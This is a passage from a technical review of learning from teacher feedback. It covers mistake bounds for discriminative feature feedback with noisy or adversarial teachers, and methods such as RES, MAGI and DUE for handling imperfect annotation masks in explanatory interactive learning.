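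A feature is any yes-or-no property. The theory assumes that the examples fall into m groups, called components, such as land mammals, marine mammals and bony fish. All examples in a component have the same label, though several components can share a label. For any two components with different labels, at least one feature is true of everything in one and false of everything in the other. For example, living in water separates bony fish, such as the seahorse, from land mammals, such as the horse, even though whales live in water too. The learner doesn't know the components, but an honest teacher's replies always agree with them.

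A mistake is a prediction with the wrong label, and the theory counts mistakes over the whole stream of examples, whatever their order. With a teacher who never errs, the learner of Dasgupta and colleagues makes at most m² mistakes. This is because each mistake either creates a rule or adds a condition to one, each of the m components has at most one rule, and no rule has more than m conditions. The limit doesn't depend on the number of possible features, which can be infinite. In a small test on 101 animals with 21 features, the learner made 14 mistakes before settling on a final list of rules. The researchers picked a separating feature at random for each reply, and all the labels were correct.

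### Letting the teacher be wrong

The 2018 paper left careless teachers as an open question, but suggested that a wrongly labelled example could be treated as its own component. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, showed that a single wrong label can then greatly increase the number of components. Suppose there are f features and every example has the label 0, so one component covers everything. The teacher then wrongly gives the label 1 to the example that has none of the features. Among the other examples are f that have exactly one feature each, all different. No two of these can share a component, because no single feature separates both of them from the example with none. The wrong label has therefore raised the number of components from 1 to at least f + 1. Dasgupta and Sabato also proved that no learner can guarantee fewer than on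 the order of m² mistakes, where m is the number of components, so with unlimited features this approach gives no useful guarantee.

They instead allowed up to k exceptions, examples where the teacher's reply breaks the assumptions. The label may be wrong for the component, or the feature may separate the two examples but not their components. An exception needn't be anyone's fault. For example, a platypus breaks most simple rules about mammals. If the teacher names a feature that doesn't even separate the two examples, the learner can see this immediately and ignore the reply.

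Their algorithm, RobustDFF, waits for confirmation. It assumes that at most s exceptions name the same feature against the same component, and it adds a condition to a rule only after s + 1 replies have named the same feature, so at least one of those replies must be genuine. It also deletes rules that collect too many conditions or too many unconfirmed features. It makes at most

$$(m+k)\,\big((s+1)(m-1)+k+2\big)$$

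mistakes, which grows with the square of k. Careless teachers would probably name different wrong features, which keeps s small, but attackers working together could all name the same one and make s as large as k.

### An algorithm that acts first and deletes later

*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gives a better bound with a simpler algorithm, SR-DFF, which acts on every reply immediately and deletes any rule that gets too long. The algorithm must be given m, but not k or s.

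1. The label of the first example becomes the default, and the list of rules starts empty.
2. When a new example arrives, the algorithm looks for a rule whose conditions it meets. If there is one, the algorithm predicts that rule's label and gives the example that created the rule as its explanation.
3. If this prediction is wrong and the teacher names the feature φ, the algorithm adds "not φ" to the rule's conditions. If the rule now has m conditions, the algorithm deletes it.
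4. If no rule fits, the algorithm predicts the default label. If that is wrong, it creates a rule with the correct label and no conditions, so the new rule fits everything.

Step 3 never deletes a sound rule. Each genuine condition excludes at least one other component, and there are only m − 1 others, so a rule with m conditions must contain a false condition or come from an exception.

The run below is an example made for this reference. Its three components are land mammals, birds and fish. Fish have fins, birds have feathers, and land mammals have neither. The first example is a trout, so the default label is "fish". The teacher gives one false reply, which is about the sardine. The label is right, but the teacher names "small" instead of "has fins". Being small separates a sardine from a horse, but mice are small too. When two rules fit, the algorithm uses the older one.

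| Animal | Prediction (explanation) | Teacher's reply | Change to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | fish (trout) | mammal | new horse rule: anything is a mammal |
| Sardine | mammal (horse) | fish, small | horse rule: not small |
| Mouse | fish (trout) | mammal | new mouse rule: anything is a mammal |
| Sparrow | mammal (mouse) | bird, has feathers | mouse rule: no feathers |
| Shark | mammal (horse) | fish, has fins | horse rule: not small, no fins |
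| Ostrich | mammal (horse) | bird, has feathers | horse rule reaches three conditions and goes |
| Cod | mammal (mouse) | fish, has fins | mouse rule: no feathers, no fins |
| Pigeon | fish (trout) | bird | new pigeon rule: anything is a bird |
| Herring | bird (pigeon) | fish, no feathers | pigeon rule: has feathers |

The table leaves out the features that the teacher names when the default label is wrong, because SR-DFF doesn't use them.

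The learner makes nine mistakes and then classifies every animal correctly. If the teacher had said "has fins" for the sardine, the learner would have made only five mistakes on the same nine animals. The false reply made the horse rule exclude mice, so the learner created a second rule for mammals and made mistakes with both. The false reply had no further effect once the horse rule was gone.

### The price of each exception

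Sabato gives the bound for SR-DFF as m(m − 1) + mk, which seems to leave out the mistakes that create rules. With one component and one exception, the formula allows one mistake, but the algorithm can make two. The first is on an example with a false label, which leads the algorithm to create a rule. The second is on the next ordinary example, which gets the wrong label from that rule, and the algorithm then deletes the rule.

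It is easy to put the missing mistakes back. By Sabato's argument, the algorithm creates at most m + k rules and deletes at most k of them. Each rule costs one mistake to create and at most m − 1 afterwards, plus one more if the algorithm deletes it. The total is

$$(m+k)\,m+k=m^2+(m+1)k$$

The bound is still linear in k, which was the main improvement over RobustDFF. In the run above, m + 1 is 4, which equals the number of mistakes the false reply added.

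Sabato also has a randomised algorithm for problems in which every component has its own label. It makes at most 2m(m − 1) + 6k mistakes on average, so each exception adds six mistakes to the bound, regardless of m. When an example fits no rule, its label shows which rule wrongly excluded it, and the algorithm removes one of the conditions responsible instead of waiting to delete the whole rule. In the run above, the mouse would have led it to remove "not small" from the horse rule. Sabato left open whether the number of mistakes added per exception can also be constant when components share labels.

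The table, calculated for this reference, compares the limits for ten components. The SR-DFF column uses the corrected formula.

| Exceptions | RobustDFF, s = 1 | RobustDFF, s = k | SR-DFF | Separate label for each component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 | 231 | 111 | 186 |
| 10 | 600 | 2,220 | 210 | 240 |
| 100 | 13,200 | 111,210 | 1,200 | 780 |

The bounds limit only the number of exceptions, so an attacker may choose where the exceptions fall in the stream and what the false replies are. The bounds treat a false label, a false feature and both at once the same way.

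This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the number of wrong replies usually grows with the length of a project. If a share ε of a long stream consists of exceptions, the SR-DFF bound approaches a mistake rate of (m + 1)ε. With ten components (m = 10) and 5% exceptions, this is 55%. With 10% exceptions it exceeds 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

Sabato shows that a learner can do much better if the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The learner first collects the features that the teacher names often, which drops false ones that come up rarely. It then searches for the list of rules over those features that makes the fewest errors on a fresh batch of labels. Its mistake rate approaches ε itself. But no efficient search method is known, and the number of examples needed grows with m⁴.

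### False replies against false labels

No experiment on masks has settled the comparison with false labels, but this theory does. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) drops the assumption about components and allows any known set of possible teachers. In the paper, d is the smallest number of mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee not to exceed when every reply is honest.

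To handle up to k exceptions, they run the best learner for honest replies and restart it whenever it has made d + 1 mistakes. Honest replies could never cause that many, so each restart uses up at least one exception, and there are at most k restarts. The total is at most

$$(k+1)\,d+k$$

For some sets of teachers, this is nearly the best possible. Even a randomised learner can't guarantee fewer than (k + 1)d − k − 2 mistakes on average against an adversary who sees its earlier actions before choosing each reply. Each exception can therefore add roughly d mistakes. When a learner receives only labels, the best bound is k plus a term that grows with the square root of k, so when k is large, each false label adds about one mistake.

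The proof uses an artificial problem built with secret sharing, a technique from cryptography. The learner needs d honest replies about the same earlier example to work out the whole labelling, and learns nothing from only d − 1. The adversary mislabels some examples, which the learner later uses as explanations. Replies about those examples are useless, but the learner can't tell until it has made d mistakes with each one.

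Ordinary problems may be less fragile. In problems with components, d is of the order of m², but an exception adds only about m mistakes for SR-DFF, and nobody has shown whether even that many are unavoidable.

Honest replies can also help a learner far more than labels do. Bar Oz and colleagues describe examples with infinitely many features, where the label is the value of one unknown feature. With labels alone, an adversary can force a mistake in every round. If the learner also gets feature feedback, the first honest reply identifies the feature and the learner makes no more mistakes. Even if one reply is false, the restart method makes at most three mistakes, so in this problem the learner is still much better off accepting corrections.

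The most recent result found is from Iverson, Lechner and Sabato's *On the Importance of Randomization in Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2026), which proves that randomised learners can sometimes do better than deterministic ones by an unlimited factor, and that in such cases the number of mistakes with exceptions need not depend on d. It also finds that an adversary who reacts to the learner can be significantly more harmful than one who fixes everything in advance, although the two are equally harmful when the learner receives only labels. A malicious annotator in XIL is closer to the adversary who reacts, because they see new explanations after each round.

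### Why the bounds don't apply to networks trained with masks

In this setting, each reply adds one named condition to one rule, and deleting that rule removes the reply's effect completely. A mask adds a term to the loss, and training mixes its effect with those of every other mask across the network's parameters, so no single part can be deleted to undo it. The damage also depends on λ, as in the linear model used earlier, so a bound based only on the number of wrong masks would be incomplete.

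The learner also has information about what a correct answer can look like. SR-DFF can recognise a bad rule by its length only because no correct rule has m conditions. Sabato gives a version that doesn't require m in advance. Its bound is worse by a logarithmic factor, and is still useful only if a small number of components describes the data well. A large network can fit almost any labelling, so a false mask rarely contradicts anything the network could learn. I know of no test, comparable to checking a rule's length, that would expose a false mask.

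SR-DFF points to the example that created the rule behind its prediction, so the teacher is always correcting the real cause and doesn't have to trust an explanation method. A network's saliency map can miss a shortcut, as GradCAM's did in Decoy MNIST. If that led honest annotators to give a wrong correction on every image, a bound that grows with each exception would be useless.

The theory also leaves out the problem that XIL was developed to solve. A teacher in this protocol replies only when the predicted label is wrong, so a network that relied on the grey square in Decoy MNIST would receive almost no corrections. The rule learner doesn't face this danger in the same form, because it builds its conditions only from features the teacher has named and would start using the grey square only if a reply mentioned it.

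## Which methods limit the damage, and at what cost?

Teso and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that guidance for annotators can't prevent every bad correction, and they called for learning algorithms that tolerate noisy ones. A neural network can't delete a bad correction the way the rule learner deletes a bad rule. Researchers have since tested several methods that allow for imprecise edges and missing regions in corrections, but these methods still assume that the annotator marked roughly the right thing.

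### Rough edges and missing regions

*RES* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a loss designed for three flaws in people's drawings. In the paper's example, a model classifies a photograph as "wild nature". The annotator's outline cuts off the edges of some wildflowers and misses one flower completely. It also divides the picture into marked and unmarked pixels, whereas the model's map has many shades.

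Let $H$ be 1 for each pixel marked relevant, −1 for each pixel marked irrelevant and 0 for the rest, and let $M$ be the model's map. A plain loss would be the total difference, $\|M-H\|$. RES changes it in four steps:

1. It subtracts a tolerance α and ignores anything below zero. If the drawing differs from the ideal map by α, even a perfect model would differ from the drawing by that much. Nobody knows the true α, so the developer has to choose it.
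2. It turns the map into yes-or-no values with a threshold $a$, chosen to agree with as many marks as possible. A hard threshold gives training no usable gradient, so RES replaces it with a steep S-shaped curve, tanh.
3. It adds a second term, which compares the original map with a blurred version of the marks, $h(H)$. The blur is either a fixed filter (RES-G) or a set of filters that training adjusts (RES-L).
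4. It multiplies everything by $u$, which is 1 on marked pixels and 0 on unmarked ones.

The loss for one image is then

$$\max\{0,\ \|(\tanh(\gamma(M-a))-H)\cdot u\|-\alpha\}+d(M\cdot u,\ h(H)\cdot u)$$

where γ sets the steepness of the curve and $d$ is a measure of distance.

The fourth step helps most with incomplete masks. If an annotator forgets to mark a flower, the squared-error version of HINT trains the model to rely on it less, whereas under RES the omission has no direct effect. The drawback is that RES doesn't penalize unmarked shortcuts either. If the annotator marks only the digit in Decoy MNIST, the formula doesn't discourage the model from using the grey square, so someone also has to mark the square as irrelevant.

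The tolerance offers less protection than it seems to, because it applies to the total difference and doesn't separate wrong marks from correct ones. Until the total falls to α, every mark influences the model as much as it would without the tolerance. A mask on the wrong object starts with a large difference, so it still does nearly all of its usual damage.

Gao and colleagues report that RES improved both accuracy and explanations when models classified people's gender and types of scene.

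*MAGI* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023), by a team that overlaps with the RES team, compared RES with other methods on deliberately roughened masks. The team randomly added or removed pixels along the edges of annotations on CT scans of the pancreas and lungs. Their own method, also called MAGI, learns how much weight to give each annotator. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Pancreas | Lungs |
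|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| One annotator's mask, picked at random | 86.4 | 66.8 |
| Average loss over all annotators' masks | 88.9 | 67.1 |
| Mask of pixels that at least half the annotators marked | 88.8 | 67.4 |
| RES-L | 89.8 | 68.4 |
| RES-G | 89.9 | 68.6 |
| MAGI | 90.0 | 69.0 |

Even with roughened masks, models did better than with labels alone, but the differences between the best methods mean little. The pancreas data had about 281 test scans, so MAGI's lead over RES-G there is less than half a scan. The models trained on only 40 pancreas images or 100 lung images, and the researchers don't report how much results varied between runs. In the pancreas results, the row for a randomly picked mask matches another method's row to three decimals on all five measures, which suggests a copying error. The researchers didn't train any model on masks without the added noise,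 so the experiment doesn't show how much the noise hurt performance.

*DUE* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) deals with larger gaps. In a 3D scan, people usually outline a tumour on only a few slices. DUE uses a generative model to fill in the slices between them many times, and gives less weight to places where the results vary. Because this is slow, a second network learns to predict the variation directly.

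The tests used 20 training scans and five runs. Performance was measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a random scan with a tumour or nodule above a random scan without one. For the pancreas, ROC-AUC was 96.8% with labels alone, 96.5% with the outlined slices and 99.6% with DUE. For the lungs, it was 97.6%, 96.6% and 98.6%. The incomplete outlines did not visibly improve performance until DUE filled in the missing ones. DUE also weights the outlines it fills in, but no run tested filling them in without weighting, so the weights may have contributed little to the gain.

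RES scored only 77.9% and 65.8% in the same comparison, but these scores are weak evidence about RES because it used a single slice from each scan, while DUE used the whole volume. Zhao and colleagues also set RES's α to 0.001, which presumably left almost no tolerance.

DUE can't detect a wrong outline. If an annotator mistakenly outlines a healthy blood vessel in two neighbouring slices, the filled-in slices will probably agree with each other and receive a high weight. *MEGL* (2024) has a similar limitation. It trains the model to produce maps for unmarked images with the same overall distribution as the annotated maps, so a common annotation error could spread to those images.

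### Robustness to changes in the masked pixels

Heo and colleagues addressed a weakness of gradient penalties, which can make a network ignore a shortcut at each training image but not between them. They left the gradient out and trained the network to give the right label even when the masked pixels change:

$$\min_\theta\sum_n\left[\ell(f_\theta(x_n),y_n)+\lambda\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell(f_\theta(x_n+\epsilon\circ m_n),y_n)\right]$$

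Here $\ell$ is the prediction loss, $m_n$ is the mask and $\epsilon$ is a change of at most κ to each pixel. The second term is the loss under the worst such change to the masked pixels. The researchers estimated this loss by averaging over random noise, searching for the worst change in several small steps, or calculating an upper bound on it.

Heo and colleagues argue for this approach using a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Each input feature has a length scale, and a long one means that the function changes slowly along that feature. Suppose the second of two features is a shortcut and the gradient with respect to it is zero at every training point. They show that changing the shortcut by δ can still change the output by an amount proportional to δr, where r is the average of 1/(length scale)². Only a small r prevents this, which means the function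 must be very smooth. In a neural network, developers can usually impose smoothness only on all features at once, which also weakens the model's use of the true evidence.

With robust training, the change in output is at most

$$2\,C\,r\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible change in the shortcut and $f_{\max}$ is the function's largest value. $C$ measures gaps in the training. It is the largest distance, along the shortcut, from any input to the nearest one on which the trained model has a low loss. Thorough training makes $C$ small, so the function doesn't have to be smooth. The proof for gradient penalties relies on an approximation for small changes, so it explains the problem better than it predicts its size.

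Robust training can become less effective as the number of irrelevant features grows, as Heo and colleagues illustrate in Proposition 1, the linear example described earlier. If the one relevant feature has noise variance 1/K, random noise of variance 1 leaves the D irrelevant features with a combined weight of D/(D + K). The relevant feature's weight is K/(D + K), which approaches zero as D grows.

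More noise helps, but the amount needed grows with the number of irrelevant pixels. By the same reasoning, noise of variance s² leaves D irrelevant features with a combined weight of D/(D + s²K). With K = 4, reducing that weight to 10% requires a variance of 36 for a 16-pixel square and 882 for a decoy covering half of an MNIST image. Searching for the worst change would avoid this problem in a linear model, where that change affects the output by κ times the sum of the absolute weights, regardless of the number of pixels. In a network, the search is only approximate, and the researchers expect it to get harder as the number of masked pixels grows.

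The table shows the percentage accuracy on the worst group of images, and the training time on the skin images as a multiple of ordinary training time. The decoy in this version of Decoy MNIST fills half the image.

| Method | Decoy MNIST | Sugar beet | Skin lesions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 2.3 |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 | not given |
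| Search for worst change | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 4.9 |
| Upper bound | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | 2.2 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 7.0 |
| Upper bound and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 | 3.5 |

Combining the two approaches helped most on Decoy MNIST, where every pixel of the decoy reveals the label. The combination also lowered ordinary accuracy less than the gradient penalty alone did. On the Salient ImageNet photographs, the penalty alone lowered accuracy by 8 points, while the penalty and the search together lowered it by less than 2. The upper bound takes less compute, but the researchers recommend it only for networks with fewer than four layers.

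All of these results come from correct masks. Heo and colleagues left incomplete masks to future work, so their method has not been shown to protect against bad feedback. It might even make some errors worse. If a mask wrongly covers the digit, the method trains the network to give the same answer however the digit changes, which is a stronger constraint than a zero gradient at one image. Ghitu and colleagues' related method lost accuracy when masks were too large.

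### Annotators who mark the wrong thing

Of the faults in this group, only rough edges have been tested directly on masks. The other defences come from research on false labels or from general practice.

| Defence | Tested on faulty corrections? | Main cost | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several annotators per image | Yes, with rough edges | several times the drawing | one that most annotators share |
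| Weighting annotators by reliability | Yes, with rough edges | several annotators and extra networks | one that most share, or that the model shares |
| Limit on one person's influence | No | less use of prolific honest annotators | one spread over many people or accounts |
| Clipping the explanation loss | No, only used to stabilise training | weaker correct masks | one that causes only a small loss |
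| Retraining without suspect masks | No | a training run for each removal | one that nobody suspects |
| Trusted shifted test set | No, only used to measure accuracy | collecting images without the shortcut | one that affects only cases outside the set |

**Several annotators.** In the MAGI experiments, averaging the loss over all the annotators' masks beat picking one mask at random by 2.4 points on the pancreas and 0.3 on the lungs. Asking five people to mark each image takes five times as long, but this may be practical when a few masks are enough. RRR needed only a few dozen correct masks on Decoy MNIST, and five people marking 50 images would draw 250 masks. Teso and colleagues suggest saving effort by requesting corrections only when labels are not enough, but in 2022 they described this problem as unexplored.

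Researchers who study false labels often weight people's answers by reliability. They estimate the true labels from everyone's answers, use those labels to estimate each person's error rate, and repeat. If three of five annotators make the same mistake, this procedure will tend to rate the two who are right as unreliable.

MAGI uses a different rule. One network learns each annotator's habits, such as drawing outlines too small or too large, and fills in masks the person didn't draw. The explanation loss is

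$$\sum_u w_u D_u,\qquad \sum_u w_u=1$$

where $D_u$ is the total distance between annotator $u$'s reconstructed masks and the model's maps. Training adjusts the weights $w_u$ to make this loss small.

If no weight can be negative, the sum is smallest when all the weight goes to whoever agrees most with the model. Suppose a model relies on the grey square, four people mark the digit as relevant and one marks the square. The formula would initially favour the person who marked the square. The model's maps change during training, so the final result is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a case. They also treated consensus masks as the truth, so their measurements couldn't reveal an error that most annotators shared.

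A project could instead rate people on images with a known answer, for example by adding an artificial shortcut and checking whether they mark it. This can catch cases where people have misunderstood the instructions in the same way, but not an attacker who recognises the test images and answers them honestly. Nobody appears to have tried it as a defence in XIL.

The linear model used earlier gives a rough estimate of how much limiting each annotator's influence could help. At λ = 10, its shifted error was 0.39 when 10% of the masks were wrong. If one annotator drew all the wrong masks, limiting that person to 5% of the total weight would lower the error to 0.28.

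In this example, lowering λ to 2.3 achieves the same improvement without identifying anyone, and it raises the error with perfect masks only from 0.20 to 0.21. The best value for a real network will differ, and choosing it requires shifted data.

**Clipping.** Friedrich and colleagues capped the explanation loss in their 2022 benchmark to keep training stable. As a defence against wrong masks, a cap could easily backfire. In the uncorrected linear model, the shortcut has a weight of 0.833 and the evidence 0.133. A gradient penalty depends on the square of the weight, so a correct mask on the shortcut initially causes 39 times as much loss as a wrong one on the evidence. A cap that discards all loss above a limit would therefore discard the correct masks first. A cap introduced after the model has switched to the evidence would mostly affect the wrong masks. Nobody seems to have tested either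 version as a defence against wrong masks.

**Reversible updates.** A project that records who drew each mask can retrain the model without one person's masks. With 20 annotators, leaving out each in turn takes 20 extra training runs, which is easy for the small networks in most XIL experiments but takes a lot of computation for large models. Comparing the resulting models reveals any annotator whose masks have an unusual effect. It does little to reveal a mistake that all 20 made, because the other 19 annotators' masks remain in every run.

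**Checking explanations.** The corrected model's maps are a poor substitute for tests of its behaviour. Training pushes the maps to agree with the masks, so bad masks can produce maps that look just as the annotators wanted. A second explainer is a better check, since GradCAM still highlighted part of the grey square after RRR had removed it from the input gradients. Friedrich and colleagues (2023) trained against both explainers, which lowered the wrong-reason score under GradCAM from 13.3% to 3.1%, with little change in accuracy but more computing time. The score under LIME was still 29.6%. These experiments used only correct masks.

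A **trusted test set** of images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label can reveal harm from wrong masks, even if every annotator made the same mistake. The people who check this set should be independent of those who draw the masks, and its images must not be used for training.

A small test set is enough to find large failures. With 100 images and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so the 20-point difference between the corrected and uncorrected models on Decoy MNIST would be obvious. Detecting a loss of one or two points takes thousands of images. An attack on a group that makes up 5% of the data would affect only five images out of 100, so each important group needs its own test set. A test set also becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly use it to choose λ or decide whose masks to keep, because they will eventually pick settings that suit those images.

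The main difficulty is that someone has to know about a shortcut before they can set out to collect images without it. If the people who build the test set overlook the same shortcut as the annotators, the test images will probably contain it too, and a model that relies on it will pass the test.
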